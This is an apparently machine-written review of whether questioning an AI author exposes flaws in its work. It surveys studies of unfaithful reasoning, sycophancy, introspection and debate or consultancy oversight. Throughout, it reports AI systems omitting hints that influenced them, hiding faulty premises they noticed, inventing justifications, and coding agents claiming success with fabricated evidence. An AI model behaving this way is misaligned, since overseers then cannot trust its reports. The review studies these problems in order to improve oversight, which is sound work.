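| Young's models, when the hint was an answer the model had supposedly already given | 35.5% |

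The wide range among Young's models suggests that AI systems don't inevitably leave out causes. Small differences mean little, because Young found in related work that three ways of classifying the same responses gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. The last row is the most relevant to an oral defense, because an AI author answering a series of questions can see its earlier answers and may repeat one for consistency while presenting it as a fresh judgment.

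Young also searched for keywords and found acknowledgments of hints about 87.5 percent of the time in the models' preliminary reasoning, compared with about 28.6 percent in their final answers. If that gap also exists in design work, a judge should ask to see the reasoning.

The judge could also ask the model directly what influenced it. Mehta (2026) tried this in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* with 11 models that had been given hints. The models mentioned the hint on their own in only 20.7 percent of cases, but when Mehta then asked whether they had noticed any hints, they said yes 99.4 percent of the time. Mehta concludes that the models had seen the hints and chosen not to report them.

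That conclusion is too strong. The question and its hint were still in the conversation, so a model could have found the hint by rereading, just as a fresh copy can find a reason by reading the code. The 20.7 percent figure also includes cases where the model ignored the hint, so it had no influence to report.

Mehta's other results show that pressing for disclosure has drawbacks. When the instructions told the models to look for hints before answering, they reported every hint in the main experiment. But in a separate test without hints, they still reported a hint 68.2 percent of the time. If half of all questions contained a hint, a report would raise the chance that a hint was present from 50 to only about 59 percent. The instruction also lowered the models' accuracy by 15.9 percentage points. An AI author told to disclose every doubtful assumption might similarly produce a long list in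 which the one about repeated messages is hard to spot.

### Evidence of introspection

Some experiments suggest that models have a limited ability to report on their own internal states. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, recorded the activity that text in capital letters produced inside a model and subtracted the activity that ordinary text produced. The difference represented the concept "all caps". Lindsey then added it to the model's activity during an unrelated conversation and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the best models tested, detected and named such concepts about 20 percent of the time under the most favorable settings, and Lindsey writes that failures "remain the norm".

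In another experiment, closer to questions about authorship, Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into the model's side of a conversation where it didn't belong, then asked about it. The model said the word was an accident. But when Lindsey also planted the concept of bread in the model's activity before the word appeared, the model said it had meant to use the word.

The text was identical in both cases and the model's answer still changed, so the model must have used something other than the text. This is evidence against the strongest version of the skeptics' first argument. But the model also described a choice it had not made as its own, so a judge could not have trusted its account.

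A model's answer can depend heavily on how the question is worded. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), researchers injected a concept into a model while it processed earlier text, removed the injection, and then asked the model whether they had injected anything. With a plain question, the probability of a "yes" was 0.3 percent after an injection and 0.2 percent without one. When the question also explained how a model might access its earlier internal states, the probability after an injection rose to 39.9 percent, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points. A judge who asked the plain question would have learned almost nothing from a "no", even though the model could often detect the injection.

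Training may help too. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) reports that when models trained to explain their own behavior began to behave differently during training, their explanations changed to match, even though their training examples had not changed. The explanations ended up describing the models better than those examples did.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, concludes that privileged access is possible for some tasks under favorable conditions but is neither universal nor reliable. A planted concept is also much simpler than the reason for a design. Even a model that could always detect "bread" might not be able to explain why it had left a check out of the payment program.

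### Explaining an idea and failing to use it

A judge might stop trying to learn the author's reasons and ask only whether the author understands the relevant ideas. If an AI author can explain why repeated messages are dangerous and how order numbers prevent a double charge, it seems likely to have built the check correctly. That inference would be reasonable for a human designer.

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that a model can answer questions about a concept correctly without understanding it. In one of their examples, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme. It then filled in a missing word in a poem with one that didn't rhyme and, when asked, correctly said that it didn't. They call this potemkin understanding, after the fake Potemkin villages.

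Mancoridis and colleagues argue that exams work for people because people misunderstand a concept in only a few ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one or two questions are enough to reveal the mistake. The researchers call a set of questions a keystone if no person could answer all of them correctly while misunderstanding the concept.

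A person who answers every question in the keystone correctly will also judge every other example correctly. But models may misunderstand concepts in ways that people never do, so a model could answer the whole keystone correctly and still misjudge other examples.

Oral defenses depend on the same assumption. Examiners ask only a few questions about a long thesis because a person who answers them well probably understands much of the rest. If an AI author's understanding has gaps in unexpected places, a good answer about lost acknowledgments is weaker evidence of how it would handle parcels.

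Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2 percent of the time. When they had defined a concept correctly, they still failed 40 percent of the time both when asked to produce an example of it and when asked to edit one. They did better at judging whether an example fit the concept. The reported failure rate for that task is 0.55 on a scale where random guessing scores 1, so the models were wrong a little more than a quarter of the time.

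One objection is that reciting a definition is too easy to count as an exam. Mancoridis and colleagues responded by also requiring correct answers to several questions about examples, but models that passed this harder test did only modestly better on further questions. Another objection is that people might fail the tasks too. The researchers reply by pointing to mistakes that they think nobody who understood the concept would make. Failure rates for people who had given correct definitions would have been more convincing, because many students can recite a definition they can't use.

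The models were also early, and results for newer types of model were mixed. In one test, a model produced an example of a concept and later judged whether the example fit. On a scale where 0 is perfect consistency and 1 is no better than chance, GPT-4o scored 0.64, while o3-mini, which was trained to reason before answering, scored 0.03. But o3-mini did worse than GPT-4o on a broader test, in which models wrote, answered and graded their own questions. So the figures don't reliably indicate how often current models would fail.

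The argument is still a good reason for judges to avoid questions about general principles. An author can answer "Why are repeated messages dangerous?" from a textbook. If a judge instead asks the author to follow the second message through the payment program line by line, the author has to apply the principle to the work, and the judge can compare each step with the code.

### Giving way, staying silent and guessing

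An AI author can also give way under questioning, like the nervous designer. Young recounts an early study in which Sharma and colleagues found that five leading AI assistants consistently shifted toward answers that users suggested.

But a changed answer is sometimes an improvement. *ReCrit* (2026), which presents a method for training models to respond better to criticism, gives an example from chemistry. A model had to say how many separate signals a molecule's carbon atoms would produce in a laboratory test. It first answered three because it assumed the molecule was more symmetrical than it is. When the user asked it to check, it reexamined the structure and correctly answered five. If it had switched from five to three instead, a judge who knew no chemistry would also have seen a challenge, a new explanation and a different number, so the judge has to ask what the model found when it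 checked.

Models can also go along with a questioner by not mentioning a faulty premise that they identified in their reasoning. *RPCBench* (2026) tested models on requests for recommendations that contained a faulty premise. Seven of the models wrote out their reasoning before answering, and in about 24,600 responses that reasoning identified the faulty premise. The final answer didn't mention it in 26.9 percent of those responses, and for one group of errors the share was 73 percent.

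Recommending products is very different from defending a design, but the same habit would be a serious problem in a review. A judge might ask, "Since the payment program ignores repeats, how often should the order program resend?" The AI author could notice that the payment program doesn't ignore repeats and still answer only the question about timing.

An AI author may also guess. Anthropic's researchers found that Claude 3.5 Haiku declines by default to answer questions about people, and that signs of a familiar name turn this default off. If the model recognizes a name but has no other information about the person, it may invent an answer. Similarly, an AI author could see a program with a familiar name and describe what such programs usually do.

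Once a model has guessed, it may invent support for the guess. In the experiment by Lehtinen and colleagues, GPT-4 almost always gave its answer before its explanation, and in 14 of its 47 wrong answers it started to explain correctly and then made something up to defend its answer. In one case it said that a loop ended on line 6, explained that line 7 was also inside the loop, and concluded that the loop ended on line 6. Lehtinen and colleagues tried a few alternatives informally and thought asking for the explanation first might help. A judge could likewise ask an AI author to trace a message through the code before saying whether the customer pays twice.

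### Coding agents and their own changes

Coding agents now describe and defend changes to real programs, so researchers can compare what the agents say with what they did. *Failure as a Process* (2026) studied agents that work by typing commands. In 26 percent of failed runs, the agent claimed success and supplied fake evidence.

Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026) give a more reassuring figure in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*. Of 23,247 pull requests (proposed changes to a program, with descriptions for reviewers) by five agents, only 1.7 percent had descriptions that differed badly from the code. The most common problem was a description of changes that the agent hadn't made.

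The two figures are compatible because one covers only failures and the other covers all proposals, most of which probably did roughly what the agent intended. Neither provides much information about global flaws. The description "The order program resends each message until it receives an acknowledgment" would count as consistent because it is accurate, even though the code it describes charges customers twice.

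*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) collected cases in which a user disputed an agent's claim and the agent then admitted that it was wrong or unsupported. One agent had reported fixing how a program set up its database, but its code discarded every setup instruction.

These cases show that a challenge can produce an admission, but not how often it does. The researchers selected cases in which the agent had admitted a fault, which left out agents that stuck to a false report. The user also needed a reason to object, and in one case found the problem only by checking the result. An agent that yields too easily when challenged would also admit to faults that don't exist.

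Recent models can do better. *PersonaCodeBench* (2026) examined sessions in which a simulated user questioned GPT-6.1 Sol about its work. In one, the model had proposed repairs to make a program run on Windows, and when the user asked about the changed code, it made clear that it had not yet implemented them. In another, the user raised an observation that the model's evidence couldn't explain, and the model eventually said so instead of making up an explanation. The researchers chose these sessions to illustrate how feedback affects the model, so they don't show how often it is this careful. But a judge needs this behavior, and it is the opposite of what GPT-4 did with the loop.

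Many working programmers seem to share the skeptics' caution. In *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), a survey of 239 practitioners, most said they initially trusted AI-written pull requests less than human ones. Before approving an AI-written change, they valued independent reasoning more than tests or explanations. Their actual reviews may be less careful than they reported. Independent reasoning is also practical only when the reviewer can follow the code the change affects.

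## Whether a judge who cannot read the whole work learns from questioning its author

Doctoral examiners have read the thesis, but someone overseeing an AI author may have read only a summary of its codebase or plan. The closest experiments are on consultancy, in which a judge who hasn't read a text questions a single expert who has. The expert may be arguing for a wrong answer.

### How a consultancy works

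In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael, Mahdi and colleagues ran consultancies about science fiction stories that averaged 27,700 characters. The judge got a question about the story and two possible answers, one of them right, but only the expert could read the story. The researchers picked at random which answer the expert had to defend, so the expert argued for the wrong one about half the time.

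The judge starts by giving a probability for each answer, usually close to 50 percent. The judge and the expert then take turns writing. The judge can ask anything in up to 750 characters, and the expert replies in up to 1,500, including up to 500 of quotation. Software highlights exact quotations, so the judge knows those words are in the story. The judge updates the probabilities each turn and decides when to stop.

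The judge's score is the base-2 logarithm of the final probability they assigned to the right answer, minus 0.05 for each time they chose to continue. A judge who stops at once with 50 percent on each answer scores -1. A judge who finishes 95 percent sure scores about -0.07 if right and -4.32 if wrong, before the penalty for continuing. Under this rule, judges do best on average by reporting how confident they really are.

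The 19 participants included 12 members of New York University's debate team. In 96 consultancies with human experts, judges chose the right answer 74 percent of the time. In 154 debates, where a second expert argued for the other answer, judges were right 84 percent of the time. Experts who had to defend a wrong answer in a consultancy fooled the judge 40 percent of the time.

The average consultancy score was -1.24, so these judges would have scored better by stopping immediately and giving each answer 50 percent. The penalty accounts for only about 0.2 of the 1.24. If the judges had reported 74 percent confidence every time, they would have averaged -0.83 before the penalty. Questioning an expert moved them toward the truth but also made them overconfident when they were wrong.

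A consultancy differs from a defense mainly because the expert has to defend an assigned answer. An expert assigned the wrong answer can read the story and deliberately hide the evidence, whereas an author may be sincerely mistaken. The judge also chooses between two stated answers, while a reviewer of the order system has the harder task of discovering that a double charge is possible.

### What the judges' questions added

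In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues ran a similar experiment with GPT-4 Turbo as the expert. Twenty-one people gave 953 verdicts on 47 questions, and language models also served as judges.

| Experts | Judges | Accuracy without an expert | After a consultancy | After a debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (Michael and colleagues) | People | About 50% | 74% | 84% |
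| GPT-4 (Michael and colleagues) | People | About 50% | 80% | 78% |
| GPT-4 Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| GPT-4 Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | GPT-4 Turbo | 48% | 54% | 76% |

GPT-4 was a poor liar, which weakens the evidence for consultancy in the second row. Judges were right 87 percent of the time when it defended the wrong answer and 74 percent when it defended the right one. Khan and colleagues made their experts more persuasive by generating up to 16 drafts of each argument and keeping the most convincing one. This made the model judge more accurate in debates but less accurate in consultancies.

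Khan and colleagues also tested whether letting human judges ask their own questions improved accuracy. In debates it made no difference. This doesn't settle the matter for a single expert, because every consultancy included questions. In half of the consultancy conditions the human judge asked them, and in the other half GPT-4 Turbo did and the human only read the transcript. The researchers found no significant difference between the two. This suggests that a person doesn't have to ask the questions, but it doesn't show that the questions are unnecessary.

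Other evidence is mixed. When Khan and colleagues extended consultancies to as many as six rounds, their model judges became more accurate, because experts defending wrong answers grew less convincing. They suggest the extra questions made the judges less deferential. But in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) found no significant difference between one round and three.

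The judges' mistakes help explain why questions added so little. Khan and colleagues found that in 74 percent of the wrong verdicts that followed a consultancy, the judge had failed to get the key evidence from the expert. Michael and colleagues put the figure at 52 percent. An expert could quote real passages that seemed to support the wrong answer and avoid the one that refuted it. If a judge asks for contrary evidence and gets none, the expert may be hiding it or there may be none to find.

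Using newer models as the experts has not improved the results of consultancy. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 argue about little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life. Judges were right 51 percent of the time before a consultancy and 49 percent afterwards. Debate raised accuracy from 41 to 58 percent.

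The judges in the debates started out wrong more often and had more room to improve, which weakens the comparison with debate. The reported percentages fit groups of roughly 80 and 92 people, and with groups that small, chance could easily produce a gap between final scores of 49 and 58 percent. The lack of improvement with consultancy is still discouraging. However, these judges had no quotations from a story, so they had less to check than the judges in the earlier experiments.

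*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested people's judgments of claims about COVID-19 and found that they were more accurate with debate than with consultancy. Among judges with mainstream views who started and stayed wrong, consultancy raised confidence about twice as much as debate did (20.0 against 9.9 percent).

### Experts who believe their answer

Kenton and colleagues came closer to testing a sincere author with "open consultancy", in which the expert defends its own answer. They used nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and reading comprehension. Gemini 1.5 Pro was the expert, and the judges were mostly weaker models. The expert's answer was right on 71 to 88 percent of questions, depending on the type of task.

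The judges were about as convinced when the expert was wrong as when the expert was right. Suppose a judge agrees with the expert 90 percent of the time in both cases. The judge will usually be right, because the expert usually is, but will reject only a tenth of the expert's wrong answers.

Kenton and colleagues selected the existing consultancies in which the assigned answer matched the one the expert gave when asked directly. They suspect that sincere errors are hard to catch because they occur on difficult questions, where the judge is also weak. An AI author's errors are also likely to occur in the difficult parts of its work.

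More recent models do better on some tasks. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) reports tests in which one model answers a question and a second accepts the answer, rejects it or challenges the weakest part of the argument. *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes a stricter version in which the second model is instructed to challenge by default. The table shows how often the second model accepted an answer that the first had never changed. GPQA Diamond is a set of graduate-level science questions, and Humanity's Last Exam is a harder set from many fields.

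| Questions | Model that answered | Model that challenged | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7 of 47 (15%) | 101 of 151 (67%) |
| GPQA Diamond | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4-mini | 2 of 45 (4%) | 83 of 153 (54%) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 134 of 417 (32%) | 24 of 96 (25%) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 110 of 298 (37%) | 158 of 215 (73%) |

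In the first row, 76 percent of all answers were right, compared with 94 percent of accepted answers. With the same two models on the harder questions, accepted answers were no more likely to be right than answers overall. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Haiku may have lacked the knowledge to check the difficult claims and challenged only those it partly understood. A judge questioning an AI author about its codebase could easily be in the same position.

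The questioning may have contributed little even to the good results. The second model could accept an answer without asking anything, and it may have rejected many wrong answers because it knew the right one. The tests did not include a version without challenges.

Zhang and colleagues also told Sonnet to defend wrong answers on purpose. Haiku accepted 6 percent of these defenses, or 9 percent when Sonnet was told to keep up a convincing defense against a smaller model. It accepted 15 percent of sincere errors. The sincere errors were few and probably fell on harder questions, but the cross-examinations of ChatGPT described earlier also caught more deliberate falsehoods than honest mistakes. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* reports a similar pattern for subjective questions. An overseer should therefore not assume that a sincere author's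 errors are easier to catch than a liar's.

Detailed answers can suggest that a student wrote the work without showing that the student understands it. The AI examiner that Sarne and colleagues used on students treats details of the code as a sign that the student wrote it, and rates correctness separately. A student who defends a bad design choice in convincing detail gets a low score for understanding but still counts as the likely author.

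### Asking for passages

A judge can learn more from an answer by asking for something to check, most simply the passage that supports it. In an experiment by Khan and colleagues, a model judge was least accurate when experts could only argue, more accurate when they could argue and quote, and most accurate when they could only quote. The experts' arguments helped the wrong side more than the right one.

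*Review the Code, Not the Story* (2026) proposes a similar rule for scientific papers. An author who disputes an AI reviewer's criticism would have to correct it by pointing to a file, configuration or log.

Quotations can still mislead, as the consultancies showed. Suppose an AI author says the payment program ignores repeated orders and cites the line that compares order numbers. The line exists, but if it comes after the line that charges the card, the customer still pays twice. The judge should ask for every line that runs between the arrival of a message and the charge, and check that nothing is missing.

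### Asking for predictions

The judge can also ask the author to predict a test result, such as which messages and charges the log will contain if the test discards the first acknowledgment. An author who believes that the payment program ignores repeats should predict two messages and one charge. If the log has two charges, the work has a flaw. If it has one message and one charge, the system charged the customer correctly, but the order program did not resend the message, and the author was wrong about why the system worked.

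Running the test would reveal the double charge even without a prediction from the author. If the author commits to a prediction before anyone runs the test, it also tests the author's understanding. The judge needs a realistic way to run the system, as spacecraft engineers have with working prototypes. The result applies only to the situation tested, so a test with a lost acknowledgment would not show what happens when an order ships in two parcels.

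### Checking at random

Zhang and colleagues worked out how much evidence a series of such checks provides. In their example, an AI system claims that a conference schedule has no conflicts. Before the conversation starts, the organizer lists everything that must be true for the claim to hold, such as that no speaker has two sessions at once. The organizer then picks a requirement at random, asks the AI for the relevant entries and compares them with the original records. The AI can't influence which requirement is picked, so a false claim has a known chance of failing however cleverly the AI answers. Clarifying questions can guide later checks but don't count as evidence.

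Suppose the list has 100 requirements, the schedule breaks one of them, and the organizer carries out each check correctly 90 percent of the time. One check has a 0.9 × 1/100, or 0.9 percent, chance of exposing the conflict, so a bad schedule passes *n* checks with a probability of at most 0.991ⁿ. Getting this probability below 5 percent takes 332 checks. Going through the whole list twice takes only 200 checks and misses the conflict about 1 percent of the time, if the organizer's errors are independent.

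Random checks are much more useful for finding widespread faults. If the schedule broke ten of the 100 requirements, 32 checks would be enough. But a global flaw may involve just one connection, and the list of requirements may omit that connection. A list for the order system probably would omit it if someone wrote the list before anyone thought of parcels.

More checking also makes good work less likely to pass. Under the rule that Zhang and colleagues analyze, one failed check ends the review. An organizer who is right 90 percent of the time has a 12 percent chance of completing 20 checks without an error. In practice, the organizer should repeat a failed check before rejecting the schedule.

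### Comparing the author with an independent reader

The other option is to give the work to a second AI system. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested this in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, using 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles. Unlike the earlier consultants, the stronger model defended an answer it had written itself, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. In another version, a copy of the stronger model also examined the answer as a critic and could agree or disagree with it.

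Hearing only the author's defense made the judge more likely to accept the answer, whether it was right or wrong. Adding a critic improved the verdicts for three of the five pairs of models, by 7 to 16 points on a 100-point measure that counts both wrong answers accepted and right answers rejected. For those three pairs, the critic reduced the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted by 7 to 10 percentage points. The critic could point to an input that broke the program, which gave the judge something to check.

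The critic's first statement produced nearly all of the benefit, and letting the author and critic reply to each other added no measurable benefit. In one set of programming tests, having a second author defend an answer did not help significantly either. These results favor an independent reading over a longer defense. But Elasky and colleagues left the judge's questions out of the main experiment because a preliminary test had found no significant effect on accuracy.

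In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at recognizing wrong answers, and the judge checked less. Without a critic, one judge worked through the answer for itself in 67 to 82 percent of the correct verdicts that researchers reviewed. With a critic, it did so in only 16 to 31 percent, because it tended to summarize what the critic said. Five pairs are too few to establish when a critic helps. In an earlier account, Elasky and Nakasako reported that debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions.

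A reader who opens the underlying files can find faults that don't show in the author's account. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) warns that AI reviewers who see only a paper's text couldn't detect even wholly invented experiments. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) compares AI-written papers with the work behind them. The papers failed 52 percent of the checks on whether the text matched the code. Failure rates ranged from 0 percent for the best AI agent to 84 percent for one of the worst. Obvious misconduct was rare. Mostly, the papers described something close to, but not quite, what the agent had done.

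These mismatches are global flaws, and nobody had to question an author to find them. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), scientists who assessed AI reviews of published papers were impressed that some of the AI reviewers had read the code. One remarked that a human reviewer would not have opened it. Another scientist thought an AI reviewer's criticism that a check was missing seemed correct. But this scientist had not read all the code, so could not rule out that the check was somewhere else, a, doubt the paper's author could have answered by naming a file.

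### The missing experiment

No one seems to have published an experiment in which an AI author answers questions about a large work of its own that contains planted global flaws. Several studies have some of these features. In *Legal Zero-Days* (2025), for example, models looked for serious errors in modified legislation, but they had no author to question.

| Study | Who answered for the work | Did the judge ask questions? | Could the judge see the whole work? | Did it contain planted flaws? |
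|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elasky and colleagues | The AI that wrote it | No | Yes | No |
| Zhang and colleagues | The AI that gave the answer | Yes | Yes | No, but some AIs defended wrong answers on purpose |
| Michael and colleagues | Someone who had read the story | Yes | No | No, but half the experts defended wrong answers |
| Sarne and colleagues | The student who submitted it | Yes | Yes | No |
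| *Legal Zero-Days* | Nobody | No | Yes | Yes |

Elasky and colleagues' study is the closest to this situation, because an AI author defends its own work and may sincerely believe the work is right. But the AI defended single programs and puzzle answers that the judge could see in full, and the errors were whichever ones the AI happened to make.

Researchers who run the missing experiment will have to decide how to plant the flaws. If they secretly remove the check on order numbers after the AI author has finished, the author's record will still describe a payment program that ignores repeats. The author's answers will conflict with the code, and a judge who asks for the relevant lines should find the flaw easily. If they instead give the author a false description of the payment program before it writes the order program, the author will build the mistake into its work and defend it sincerely.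 The second method is harder for the judge and closer to how the double charge arose.
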